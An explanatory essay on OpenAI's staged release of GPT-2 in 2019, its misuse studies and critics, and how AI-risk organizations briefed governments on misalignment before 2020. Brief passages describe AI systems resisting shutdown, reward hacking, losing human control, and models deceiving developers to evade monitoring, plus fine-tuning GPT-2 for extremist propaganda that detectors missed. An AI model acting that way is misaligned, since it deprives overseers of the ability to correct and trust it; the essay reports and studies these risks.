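On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish most of it. OpenAI had trained the model on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. It made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water, and only about half its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects like Brexit. But it set records on several standard language tests without any training for them.

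AI researchers usually published a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone could run it or adapt it. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It kept back the largest, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training code and data. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it had "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and gave four examples:

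- misleading news articles
- impersonation of people online
- automated abuse and fake content on social media
- automated spam and phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money

All of these would have fitted easily into the 2018 report on malicious use. Dario Amodei, Clark and Brundage, three of the seven people who wrote the announcement, had also co-written the report. Dafoe, who had co-written the report too, commented on a draft of the announcement, as did Rebecca Crootof, who had attended the Oxford workshop. The report had raised the question of whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, and GPT-2 gave Amodei, Clark and Brundage a chance to try this.

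OpenAI's backers had worried about AGI, but the GPT-2 announcement does not mention AGI or misalignment. It comes closest when it quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which predicted that "safety and security concerns" would lead the company to publish less. The omission was reasonable because GPT-2 only continued whatever text it received, so people using it to deceive others was a much more plausible danger than losing control of the model.

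### From February to November

In May OpenAI began to call its approach "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time to study each before the next. The table lists the model sizes as OpenAI later corrected them, and the credibility scores readers gave to news stories generated by the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Mean credibility, from 1 to 10 |
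|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI said it released the 355-million-parameter version in May because it thought this version was much less open to misuse than the largest and believed many other groups could already train something similar. It also began sharing the unreleased versions with selected outside researchers. By August it had four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

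### Credibility, detection and misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported findings by OpenAI and its partners, including credibility tests run by Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. Kreps and McCain first gave each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article and chose the three or four most readable of 20 continuations. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible. For the two larger versions, the figure was around 75%, roughly the same as for real articles.

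Hand-picking the best articles makes a model look better than it is, and a spammer who wanted thousands of articles could not select them that way. So for a second study, Kreps and McCain had each version write 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the better stories. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into the scores in the table.

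The 355-million-parameter version did significantly worse than the other two, but the difference between those two was small enough to be due to chance. Readers often noticed errors and explained them away because the story seemed plausible, though one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

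OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the last one. This reasoning has a weakness, because small increases can add up to a large one when a developer compares each model only with the one before it. The increase from 355 to 774 million parameters was significant, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million version by the time of the second study. When it announced that release in August, OpenAI cited an early group of readers, 72% of whom had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. It said such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

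Software recognized GPT-2's writing better than people did, but not well enough to rely on. A simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words correctly classified 88% of texts when the machine-written half came from the smallest version and 74% when it came from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector was about 95% accurate on the largest version, but less accurate on texts shorter than about 70 words.

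OpenAI estimated that a website would need a detector of machine-written text that is at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by machines. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine posts would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag only 990.

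To test a more deliberate kind of misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings. The resulting models produced propaganda mostly consistent with each ideology. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of it. But GROVER almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so if it flagged even 1% or 2% of a group's posts, investigators would have reason to suspect that the group was using a language model.

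OpenAI also looked for people misusing GPT-2. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and defense and intelligence officials. They found people discussing misuse, and a few who announced plans, but no sign that anyone had written the necessary code. Most seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the discussions, which had declined by mid-May.

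In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was better evidence about amateurs than about governments or organized criminals, whom OpenAI admitted it could not easily observe, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The evidence was also limited because, for most of the nine-month release, few people had a model as good as the full version.

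### The objections

Many AI researchers disliked the decision from the start. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post, the most prominent complaint in the press and on Twitter was that OpenAI wanted publicity. OpenAI had made that complaint easier to believe by letting a few news outlets try a demo of the model. In a post that Zeus News reproduced, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton mocked the "puffy press release" and its animation of dancing text. He reminded readers that a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words.

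Another objection came from Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine learning research, who argued that secrecy would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying the work, VentureBeat reported. Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell answered that they were not highly confident the model would do more good than harm, and that OpenAI might give access to vetted researchers. The partnership program that followed only partly met Anandkumar's complaint. Each partnership took long negotiations, and the standard contract required partners to submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher and let OpenAI block publication on safety grounds.

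The Electronic Frontier Foundation criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without enough evidence, but did not say whether it should have released the model. The foundation's critics took misuse seriously, as Peter Eckersley of the foundation had helped write the 2018 report. Their objection was the most useful one, since the tests with Cornell and Middlebury later supplied some of the missing evidence.

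Opinion was divided. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, made a case for release but declined to say whether OpenAI had been wrong. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The reply argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that AI research could not continue safely unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

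### Practice for stronger systems

OpenAI's main answer to the charge of exaggeration was that withholding the full model was also practice. In February it called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected AI researchers to need rules about publication eventually, as biologists and computer security experts already did, and wanted to start the discussion early. FLI later made a similar argument that a weapons treaty would be practice for governing AGI, but OpenAI could practice without persuading any government.

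Other groups had released larger language models since August, so by November withholding GPT-2 offered little protection. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, mainly to give developers of "future powerful models" a complete example of a staged release.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. It said that a developer with this expectation could prepare only by practicing on weak systems, treating them with more caution than they seemed to need, as it had done with GPT-2. Brundage, who had left the company, disputed this account, replying that "none" of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he also accused OpenAI of making caution look foolish so that it could keep releasing models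 until somebody proved them dangerous.

The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. The February announcement gave misuse as the reason for withholding the model and did not predict a sudden leap. But Brundage denied only that the team had expected a leap, and OpenAI had openly said it was preparing for stronger systems. Its concern about misuse was still more than an excuse to practice for them, because a company that cared only about AGI would have had little reason to spend months watching the forums where spammers and extremists talked.

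### Clark's second thoughts

Clark, by then at Anthropic, reconsidered the episode in June 2024 in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter. He explained that the team had been studying how language models improve with size. When they looked at GPT-2, they were also thinking of the stronger models that OpenAI could build by making it larger. This helps explain why their warnings seemed excessive to people who were considering only GPT-2.

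Clark thought the team had correctly predicted how people would misuse language models. People had since used them for every harm on OpenAI's list, but mostly with much better systems that came out years later, and with less serious effects so far than he had expected. The team had also missed what he considered probably the most disruptive use, mass-producing low-quality text to make money online. He attributed part of the error to the team imagining what "an evil OpenAI" would do. Few malicious groups had comparable skills, and misuse spread only after products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use.

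He also agreed with some of the critics. OpenAI had tested whether people believed machine-written news, but it had not done similar tests on impersonation, for example, so outsiders had little reason to trust its warnings. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged more people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong.

The evidence on whether other researchers followed OpenAI's example is mixed. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it was possible. But Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had built his own version and planned to publish it, changed his mind after talking to other researchers. GROVER, another language model, was also released gradually.

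Clark's last objection was that controls on such a cheap technology could not have held. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019, after doubling a public estimate to be safe, and at no more than $500 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave a figure of about $20. The low cost is a strong argument against keeping such a model secret permanently, but a weaker one against a nine-month delay. OpenAI had hoped, in the words of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), "to buy time" for tests and for the public to adapt.

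The experience made Clark warier of strict AI laws, including licensing for developers, that are based on predictions about future systems. He still supported the 2019 announcement's recommendation that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

### Staged release after GPT-2

Few companies have released models in stages the way OpenAI did with GPT-2. One difficulty is that models can leak. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website before publishing the model's parameters, but somebody leaked them after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). OpenAI largely stopped publishing language models. When its chief operating officer announced plans for an open one in spring 2025, he called it "our first since GPT-2" (Willison, 2025).

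OpenAI now prefers what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches how people use it and improves the safeguards. Brundage considers GPT-2 an early example. In 2019, however, OpenAI held back each larger version while it studied the smaller ones, but in its 2025 account it relies more on what it learns after a release. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would. Hamza Chaudhry of FLI feared that the public would encounter harmful capabilities before the company had dealt with them.

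OpenAI has kept the option of restricting a dangerous system to trusted users. In 2026, the leading American companies hosted their best models on their own servers, so they could give customers different levels of access without publishing a smaller model first. They could also withdraw a model after releasing it, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

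## What governments were told about misalignment, and why it was little

Governments heard about misalignment before 2020. Bostrom described it to UN delegates in 2015, and several AI-risk organizations explained it to the White House in writing in 2016. But these organizations rarely asked governments to do more about misalignment than pay for research, while they wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons.

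### Bostrom and Tegmark at the United Nations

On October 7, 2015, Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at UN headquarters in New York, at a meeting about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Georgia organized the meeting with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), partly to share its national plan for managing such materials. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended. In *AI safety at the United Nations*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that the invitation was to speak about "how to avoid AI risk".

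Bostrom told the UN delegates that the most critical challenge of superintelligence was controlling it, Gizmodo reported. He said the solutions that "immediately spring to people's minds" turn out to fail, and that researchers would need better ones before anyone built such a system. He also talked about human extinction. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) reports him saying that human activity was a far bigger threat to humanity's future over the next century than natural disasters. He had avoided discussing extinction when he addressed AI researchers at the Royal Society that year, perhaps because he worried more about offending scientists than diplomats.

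His recommendations were mostly for researchers, so an ambassador who shared his worry would have had nothing to propose. He wanted a new field of work on the control problem that would attract leading mathematicians and computer scientists, and he wanted safety researchers to collaborate closely with AI developers. He also wanted everyone involved in long-range AI projects to commit to the common good.

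In its account of the briefing, UNICRI left out the control problem, gave the aims as responsible development and preventing misuse, and warned that terrorists might use autonomous systems to deliver dangerous materials. Here the emphasis on misuse came from the UN body, after its guests had talked about losing control. UNICRI later set up a center on AI and robotics. One of the center's stated aims was to improve policymakers' knowledge so that any policies would be "balanced" (UNICRI, 2016).

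### The White House asks for advice

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public how the United States should prepare for AI. It received 161 responses, according to the White House's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects passages on safety and the long term.

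MIRI's reply gave the fullest explanation of misalignment. Nate Soares, its director, wrote that researchers feared systems might "pursue their programmed goals all too well" when those goals differed from what the designers intended, not that machines would become conscious and rebel. MIRI compared this to writing a tax code. Legislators hope that people who pursue their own interests within the rules will produce good results, but taxpayers find loopholes. An advanced AI system might find loopholes much faster, and without the goodwill and common sense that restrain people.

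MIRI also quoted a more mathematical version by Stuart Russell. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, the managers of a chemical plant might tell a system to raise output and cut costs, without mentioning the river beside the plant. If dumping waste in the river saves even a little money per ton, the system will dump as much as it can. Here n is three and k is two, because the objective includes output and cost but omits the river's pollution, which matters most to the people downstream.

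Bostrom replied for FHI with four research topics that he called "shovel ready", a phrase usually applied to building projects that could start at once:

- scalable oversight: making a system behave as if people were watching it closely, even when it gets little feedback
- interruptibility: making sure a system has no incentive to resist when people try to stop it
- reward hacking: preventing a system from meeting its objective literally but destructively, for example by causing problems so that it can earn rewards for solving them
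- value learning: working out what people want without asking them directly, even though people are not perfectly rational

Aguirre, writing for FLI, warned that people might gradually cede control to AI systems because the systems would become too complex to understand and too efficient to do without. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI said that public funding could help researchers address alignment early. Huw Price of CSER quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who tried in the 1960s to put a value on an "ultraintelligent machine". Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to Britain and multiplied it by a million, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value could be negative.

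An official who read these replies would have understood misalignment fairly well but found almost nothing to enact. MIRI and FLI asked for research, and MIRI advised against "broad regulatory interventions" but suggested incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing. DeepMind's reply, printed in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), went further on weapons, urging the government to support a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that people do not meaningfully control.

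Many of the other replies were dismissive. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on "the idea that machines can obtain sentience", the misunderstanding that MIRI had tried to correct. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The main American association of AI researchers told OSTP that most of its field was skeptical of Bostrom's superintelligence. One citizen asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, then made one of the alignment researchers' points, that a machine might understand that people could turn it off and not want them to.

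The White House responded in October with a report by the National Science and Technology Council (2016). The council summarized the argument for an intelligence explosion, including the possibility of extinction, and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The council thought the best way to prepare was to "attack the less extreme risks already seen today", such as threats to security and privacy, while funding research on longer-term risks.

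The White House published this argument in 2016, before Brundage gave much the same reason for working on misuse and Aguirre gave it for a weapons treaty. The argument is persuasive about building expertise but weaker as a claim about policy, because some measures, such as preparing to halt the development of a dangerous system, make sense only if the fears are justified. Nobody had proposed such measures to OSTP in any detail, so the council could easily conclude that the two sets of policies were the same.

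MIRI, the organization that worried most about misalignment, called the result "very promising" and thought the recommendations on AGI reasonable, even though the government had read about the problem and decided not to base policy on it. MIRI had asked for research and attention, and that request seems to have been sincere.

### Finland, Oxford and Brussels

In 2017 a report paid for by a government considered AI directly as a threat to human survival. Finland's foreign ministry funded the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism ran together. The report lists AI among the leading existential risks, with nuclear war and engineered pandemics. More than 50 researchers and policymakers then helped choose three recommendations from over 100 proposals:

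- rules for research on geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight
- international planning exercises for severe engineered pandemics
- more international attention to existential risk in general

None of the three was specifically about AI. The selection method may explain part of this. The Future of Humanity Institute described a workshop the same project held in Oxford, where participants looked for concrete objectives for the next five to ten years. A pandemic planning exercise fits that description well, but few people in 2017 could have said what a similar exercise for misaligned AI would involve.

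One of the Asilomar principles, which FLI published the same year, advised against assuming any upper limit on what AI might do. Brundage called this "capability caution".

*AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, by Allan Dafoe, which FHI published in August 2018, included superhuman AI that does not share human values among the extreme risks, along with lasting totalitarianism and war between great powers. But Dafoe was writing questions for researchers, and he made few requests of governments. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, he had said that superhuman AI in strategically important areas was likely within several decades and could pose existential risks. A slide he made for a workshop on machine learning and security starts with surveillance, nuclear stability and military advantage, and ends with a category called "Accident/Emergent/Other Risks". An alignment researcher would have known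 what that category included, but other people might not have.

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a 52-member expert group on AI that included Tallinn. The group negotiated over long-term concerns while writing the European Union's ethics guidelines. It published a draft that December and a final text in April 2019, and both discussed autonomous weapons and longer-term concerns.

The final text was slightly firmer on weapons than the draft. Both versions warned of an uncontrollable arms race and supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position, but the group dropped the draft's remark that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

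The section on longer-term concerns became vaguer between the draft and the final text. In the draft, the group admitted that its members disagreed sharply about the subject and asked the public for comments. Its examples were conscious machines, machines that act as moral agents, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The final text still recommended assessing such concerns regularly, but it moved the examples to a footnote and added that many people considered them unrealistic. Neither version explains how a system could pursue the wrong goal. Tallinn belonged to the group, but he was only one of its 52 members.

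The group also found weapons a difficult subject. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had helped draft its "red lines", complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry representatives had managed to reduce them to "critical concerns". He had wanted to rule out both autonomous weapons and AI that people could no longer understand or control.

### Ridicule

Miles Brundage gave the clearest explanation at the time of why people in the field were cautious. In June 2017, eight months before the report on malicious use, 80,000 Hours interviewed him in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). He also wrote an accompanying career guide. 80,000 Hours later added newer reading to the guide, but much of the text dates from 2017.

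Brundage told Wiblin that there was "some risk of discrediting yourself or your cause by being too alarmist". His *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* likewise warned that people could discredit the field by describing the problem in a sensationalist way. The replies to OSTP show that this fear was realistic. One of them, *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Castro and New, 2016), urged officials not to give in to "alarmist narratives" about a threat to humanity.

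This is direct evidence of intention, because Brundage wanted his colleagues to think about how they sounded. But his advice concerned tone and the quality of the analysis. Wiblin took it to mean that newcomers should copy the measured way Brundage and Bostrom spoke, and Bostrom spoke about superintelligence. Brundage also expected Terminator pictures no matter what anyone did, and thought that saying nothing was risky too. The White House did not ridicule the people who wrote to it about misalignment, and its report cited a MIRI paper.

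### An arms race

In the guide, Brundage warned that people could make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that machine intelligence gives a country an advantage over its rivals, without saying enough about cooperation. He told Wiblin it was unclear whether governments should lead on long-term issues if that would only intensify the race.

He mentioned an FHI paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which models such a race mathematically. Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's system may then cause a disaster. In the model, the danger can increase when the teams know more about each other's progress. If so, telling a government how close its rivals are could increase the danger. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in 2018 that even talking about an AI race can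 be dangerous, whether or not one exists.

The risk of prompting a race is a good reason not to advertise the power of AGI. It is a weaker reason to avoid discussing misalignment, since a leader who believes that the winner will lose control of the machine has less reason to race. In practice the two topics are hard to separate, because misalignment is catastrophic only if the system is very powerful. A general who was warned about misalignment might remember only the power.

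The concern about races also weakened somewhat in 2017, because keeping quiet could no longer prevent governments from thinking of AI as a contest. In July China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

### Premature rules

MIRI advised OSTP against broad regulation because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and because AI research might save lives and solve social problems in the meantime. FLI had similarly argued that the best way to handle powerful technology was to speed up safety research without impeding the technology. Hagemann quoted FLI's statement approvingly in the same reply in which he mocked doomsday scenarios.

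Opposition to early rules is a much better explanation for how little these organizations asked of governments than for any silence about misalignment. MIRI described misalignment at length in the same document where it advised against regulation. FLI was campaigning for a weapons treaty at the time, so it can't have objected to binding rules in general.

### Nothing definite to ask for

The lack of a workable proposal is the best-supported explanation, because Brundage gave it at the time and others recalled it later. In 2017 he told Wiblin that researchers knew what they wanted to avoid but did not yet have "anything super actionable". In the guide he advised people to do research before advocacy, given the "limited set of good proposals currently available to promote". Campaigners against autonomous weapons could state their demand in a sentence, but nobody could do the same for misalignment.

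Bostrom had recommended something similar in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He advised readers to prefer work that would be useful in a wide range of scenarios, and chose two kinds: strategic analysis, and building up the people and institutions that could act on it later. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak about AI risk at UN* recalled Bostrom saying that policy could not help with AI yet, except perhaps through more funding. That is hearsay, but it fits the book and what he asked for in New York.

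The shortage of proposals persisted even though FLI had paid people to write some. Its grant to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) funded a joint center with Cambridge to "develop policies to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others", according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*. The center was to focus explicitly on the long term. It employed Brundage, according to the *FHI Annual Review 2016*. If someone with that job said there was little to propose, he was probably describing a real difficulty.

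Still, the researchers had some ideas. Brundage sketched one for Wiblin, stressing that he had not fully worked it out. Developers would have to accept safety monitoring to get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power. An organization that wanted to bring misalignment to officials' attention could have developed that idea and argued for it, as FLI did with a weapons treaty before anyone had agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons.

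### A technical problem, decades away

Many people in the field thought solving alignment was mainly a job for mathematicians and computer scientists. In 2016 MIRI called technical research "the best available tool" for addressing concerns about advanced AI. All four of Bostrom's topics for the White House were technical too. On this view, a government could help most by funding research, and there was little point in explaining the details to a defense minister.

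But MIRI pointed out in the same reply that technical research was not the whole solution, because developers in a race have a reason to neglect it. Brundage told Wiblin that this incentive problem had received less attention than the technical one, and he considered it particularly important in the long run. Governments knew something about incentive problems, but not about the mathematics in the technical research.

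All of this seemed less urgent because many people expected AGI to take a long time. The National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. President Obama told *Wired* in 2016 that it would be prudent to look for signs of general intelligence, since people might see it coming over "three decades, five decades". He had asked his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers.

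However, a long wait is a poor reason to delay preparation that also takes a long time. In the guide, Brundage called policy questions urgent because solutions could take years to put into practice and AI could advance suddenly. Not all forecasts were distant, either. In a survey that the White House cited, half of the AI researchers had put the chance of human-level AI by 2040, then only 24 years away, at 50% or more.

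### Near-term and long-term concerns

These reasons all depend on treating misalignment as a separate, long-term issue. In the guide, Brundage listed driverless cars, biased algorithms and surveillance as short-term issues. He defined long-term issues as those that would arise only once AI was far more advanced, or would be much more severe then. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy specifically concerned highly capable future systems.

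Brundage thought short-term work was less likely than long-term work to have a large impact, because more people were already doing it. But he thought it would be a useful step for many people towards "more pressing questions", since it would give them "skills and credibility". Few statements from before 2020 come closer to describing work on nearer problems as a means to an end. But this was published career advice for individuals, and he did not suggest that anyone should tell governments about misuse in the hope of interesting them in misalignment later.

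In January 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that researchers were splitting into two communities, one concerned with privacy, bias and accountability today and the other with the effects of much more capable systems, and that this split was harmful. They wrote that the concerns were connected, because decisions about present systems would shape how people developed and governed later ones. Brundage also rejected the distinction that year, in his second interview with 80,000 Hours. If Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were right, someone working on misuse was already doing part of the long-term work. They argued for connecting the two subjects openly, so their article is poor evidence that either of them wanted to hide one behind the other.

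### Misuse and weapons as serious problems

A simpler explanation than strategy is that many of the people who worked on misuse and weapons thought these were serious problems. Russell joined the weapons campaign through a human rights group, and Avin believed that hardly anyone had studied malicious use. When Wiblin asked Brundage what he worked on, Brundage brought up the Islamic State's armed drones, automated fake news and surveillance by authoritarian governments. Brundage and Avin were both talking to effective altruists, so they had no need to bring up misuse as a substitute for superintelligence.

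In the guide, Brundage asked whether limiting autonomous weapons was desirable on the whole, and whether limits might push development underground or towards less responsible groups. These questions also suggest that he saw weapons as more than a convenient introduction to AI risk, since he would otherwise have had little reason to ask them.

This explanation accounts for why people worked on misuse, but not for why they said so little to governments about a danger that many of them thought greater. Brundage's job also complicates it, because FLI paid for a center on the long-term effects of AI, and Brundage, the center's policy researcher, then wrote a report that looked five years ahead. He may have done so because he found the subject important, it was tractable, and it would give him experience for later. All three reasons appear in his interviews, and they are compatible.

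### The grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made its largest AI policy grant until then, $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology and national security. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' advanced research organization and earlier worked at FHI.

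Open Philanthropy said that whether AI benefited society would depend partly on how well policymakers understood its benefits and risks. It expected people to call on governments to do more as AI became more powerful, and wanted officials to have good analysis when that happened. It did not ask CSET to campaign about misalignment. CSET's early subjects included computer chips, China's AI industry, and the supply of skilled workers.

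Open Philanthropy, a funder with long-term concerns, deliberately chose to pay for expertise with this grant, to prepare for a time when somebody would have a proposal to make. This fits what Brundage had told Wiblin and Bostrom's advice of 2014. It fits less well with the fear of encouraging a race, since a think tank that studies AI as a matter of national security will inevitably compare the United States with China. Open Philanthropy evidently thought that having well-informed officials was worth that risk.

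### What participants remembered later

In 2023, after ChatGPT had led heads of government to discuss AI, a LessWrong user posted the question *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, referring to public attention. The discussion includes most of the reasons above, as well as a lack of people, which Brundage had not emphasized in 2017.

One commenter was a junior researcher at FHI in about 2019. Colleagues there had noticed growing hostility between researchers in "AI ethics" and "AI safety". He suggested remedies, such as having the two groups attend each other's conferences, but no one had time to work on the problem. A project to test ways of talking to the public about extreme risks failed for the same reason. He estimated that subjects which each deserved a whole organization got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

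Other commenters remembered deliberate restraint. They said people around MIRI and LessWrong had distrusted mass persuasion and sometimes discouraged anyone who wanted to try it, which is different from choosing to talk about misuse instead. Several also recalled the old assumption that a brilliant programmer might build AGI in a basement. If so, governments could do little about it. By 2017, however, Brundage was telling Wiblin there was "pretty much no chance" of an unknown person overtaking the leading organizations.

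A commenter who had worked in Washington for a year and a half said that, in his experience, people there who worked on AI policy, CSET's field, put the chance of extinction from AI at between 0.5% and 10%, while 30% or more was common on LessWrong. People with the lower estimates would naturally care more about policies that also help if no catastrophe occurs. Another commenter rejected the question because so many researchers and governments had begun to take the risk seriously.

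These memories are weaker evidence than Brundage's interview, because the commenters knew how things had turned out and the person who asked the question admitted to hindsight. But the commenters agree that there was no overall plan for addressing governments or the public, which makes it less likely that there was a coordinated decision to present misuse in place of misalignment. Individuals could still have made that choice on their own.

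MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new priority was public communication and policy. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to "hit the brakes" on the most advanced AI for a very long time. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff recruited for technical research could do this work. MIRI had asked the White House for research when it thought research might be enough, and asked governments to stop developing the most advanced AI once it no longer thought so. This change doesn't show what MIRI's motives were in 2016, but it makes a hidden policy agenda at that time less plausible.

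## What the focus on misuse and weapons cost, and what it gained

By the time MIRI turned to campaigning in 2024, governments were already discussing how people might lose control of AI. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had drawn their attention to this, and a year later more than two dozen countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. If years of talking about misuse and weapons left the AI-risk organizations badly prepared, that should show in what they asked for and in the rules that followed.

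### Proposals in 2023

On March 22, 2023, only eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked outright whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In April FLI gave governments seven recommendations, including independent audits, legal liability and controls on access to computing power. The only one that dealt directly with misalignment was more money for safety research, which MIRI had already requested from the White House in 2016.

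Others were less ready for the sudden change. One alignment researcher at a commercial laboratory wrote that year that it was a surprise. The researcher had expected the field's demands to grow gradually as it persuaded more people, and would have wanted some "huge asks" prepared if there had been more warning.

This cost was real, but work on misuse probably did not cause it. Brundage had blamed the shortage of proposals on unanswered research questions, and people who had studied misuse later filled part of the gap. Five people who co-wrote the 2018 report, including Avin, Clark and Dafoe, helped write *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023), which appeared two months after the pause letter. The paper proposed testing whether a model could do serious harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack, and whether it tended to do harm without being instructed to.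 A government could require both kinds of tests without taking a position on superintelligence.

The proposals gave the least detail on how to stop AI development. MIRI published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* in 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. It compares several ways the world might handle advanced AI and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except one, in which governments build an "off switch" and then halt development. MIRI was still urging American security officials to help answer "key research questions" and to build the ability to halt dangerous work. Researchers could have started on those questions in 2017, and work on a weapons treaty or a report on criminals could not replace that research.

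### Misuse and misalignment in safety frameworks

Another possible drawback is that officials learned to think of AI risk as misuse and wrote their rules accordingly. We can roughly check this against what companies and governments have produced since 2023. The leading companies have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the precautions they will take if they find them. At Bletchley, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by Bengio. The European Union's code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

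The table shows when each document first covered misuse, a model's ability to operate without people, and the possibility that a model has the wrong goals or deceives its developers.

| Document | Misuse | Operating without people | Wrong goals or deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | September 2023 | October 2024 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | December 2023 | April 2025 |
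| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | May 2024 (interim) | May 2024 (interim) | May 2024 (interim) |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 |

The companies took nine to 16 months to add misalignment in the strict sense, while the public documents included it from the start. At Bletchley, governments had already named "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the same sentence. SB 53 covers models that help people make weapons of mass destruction and models that evade their developer's control. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

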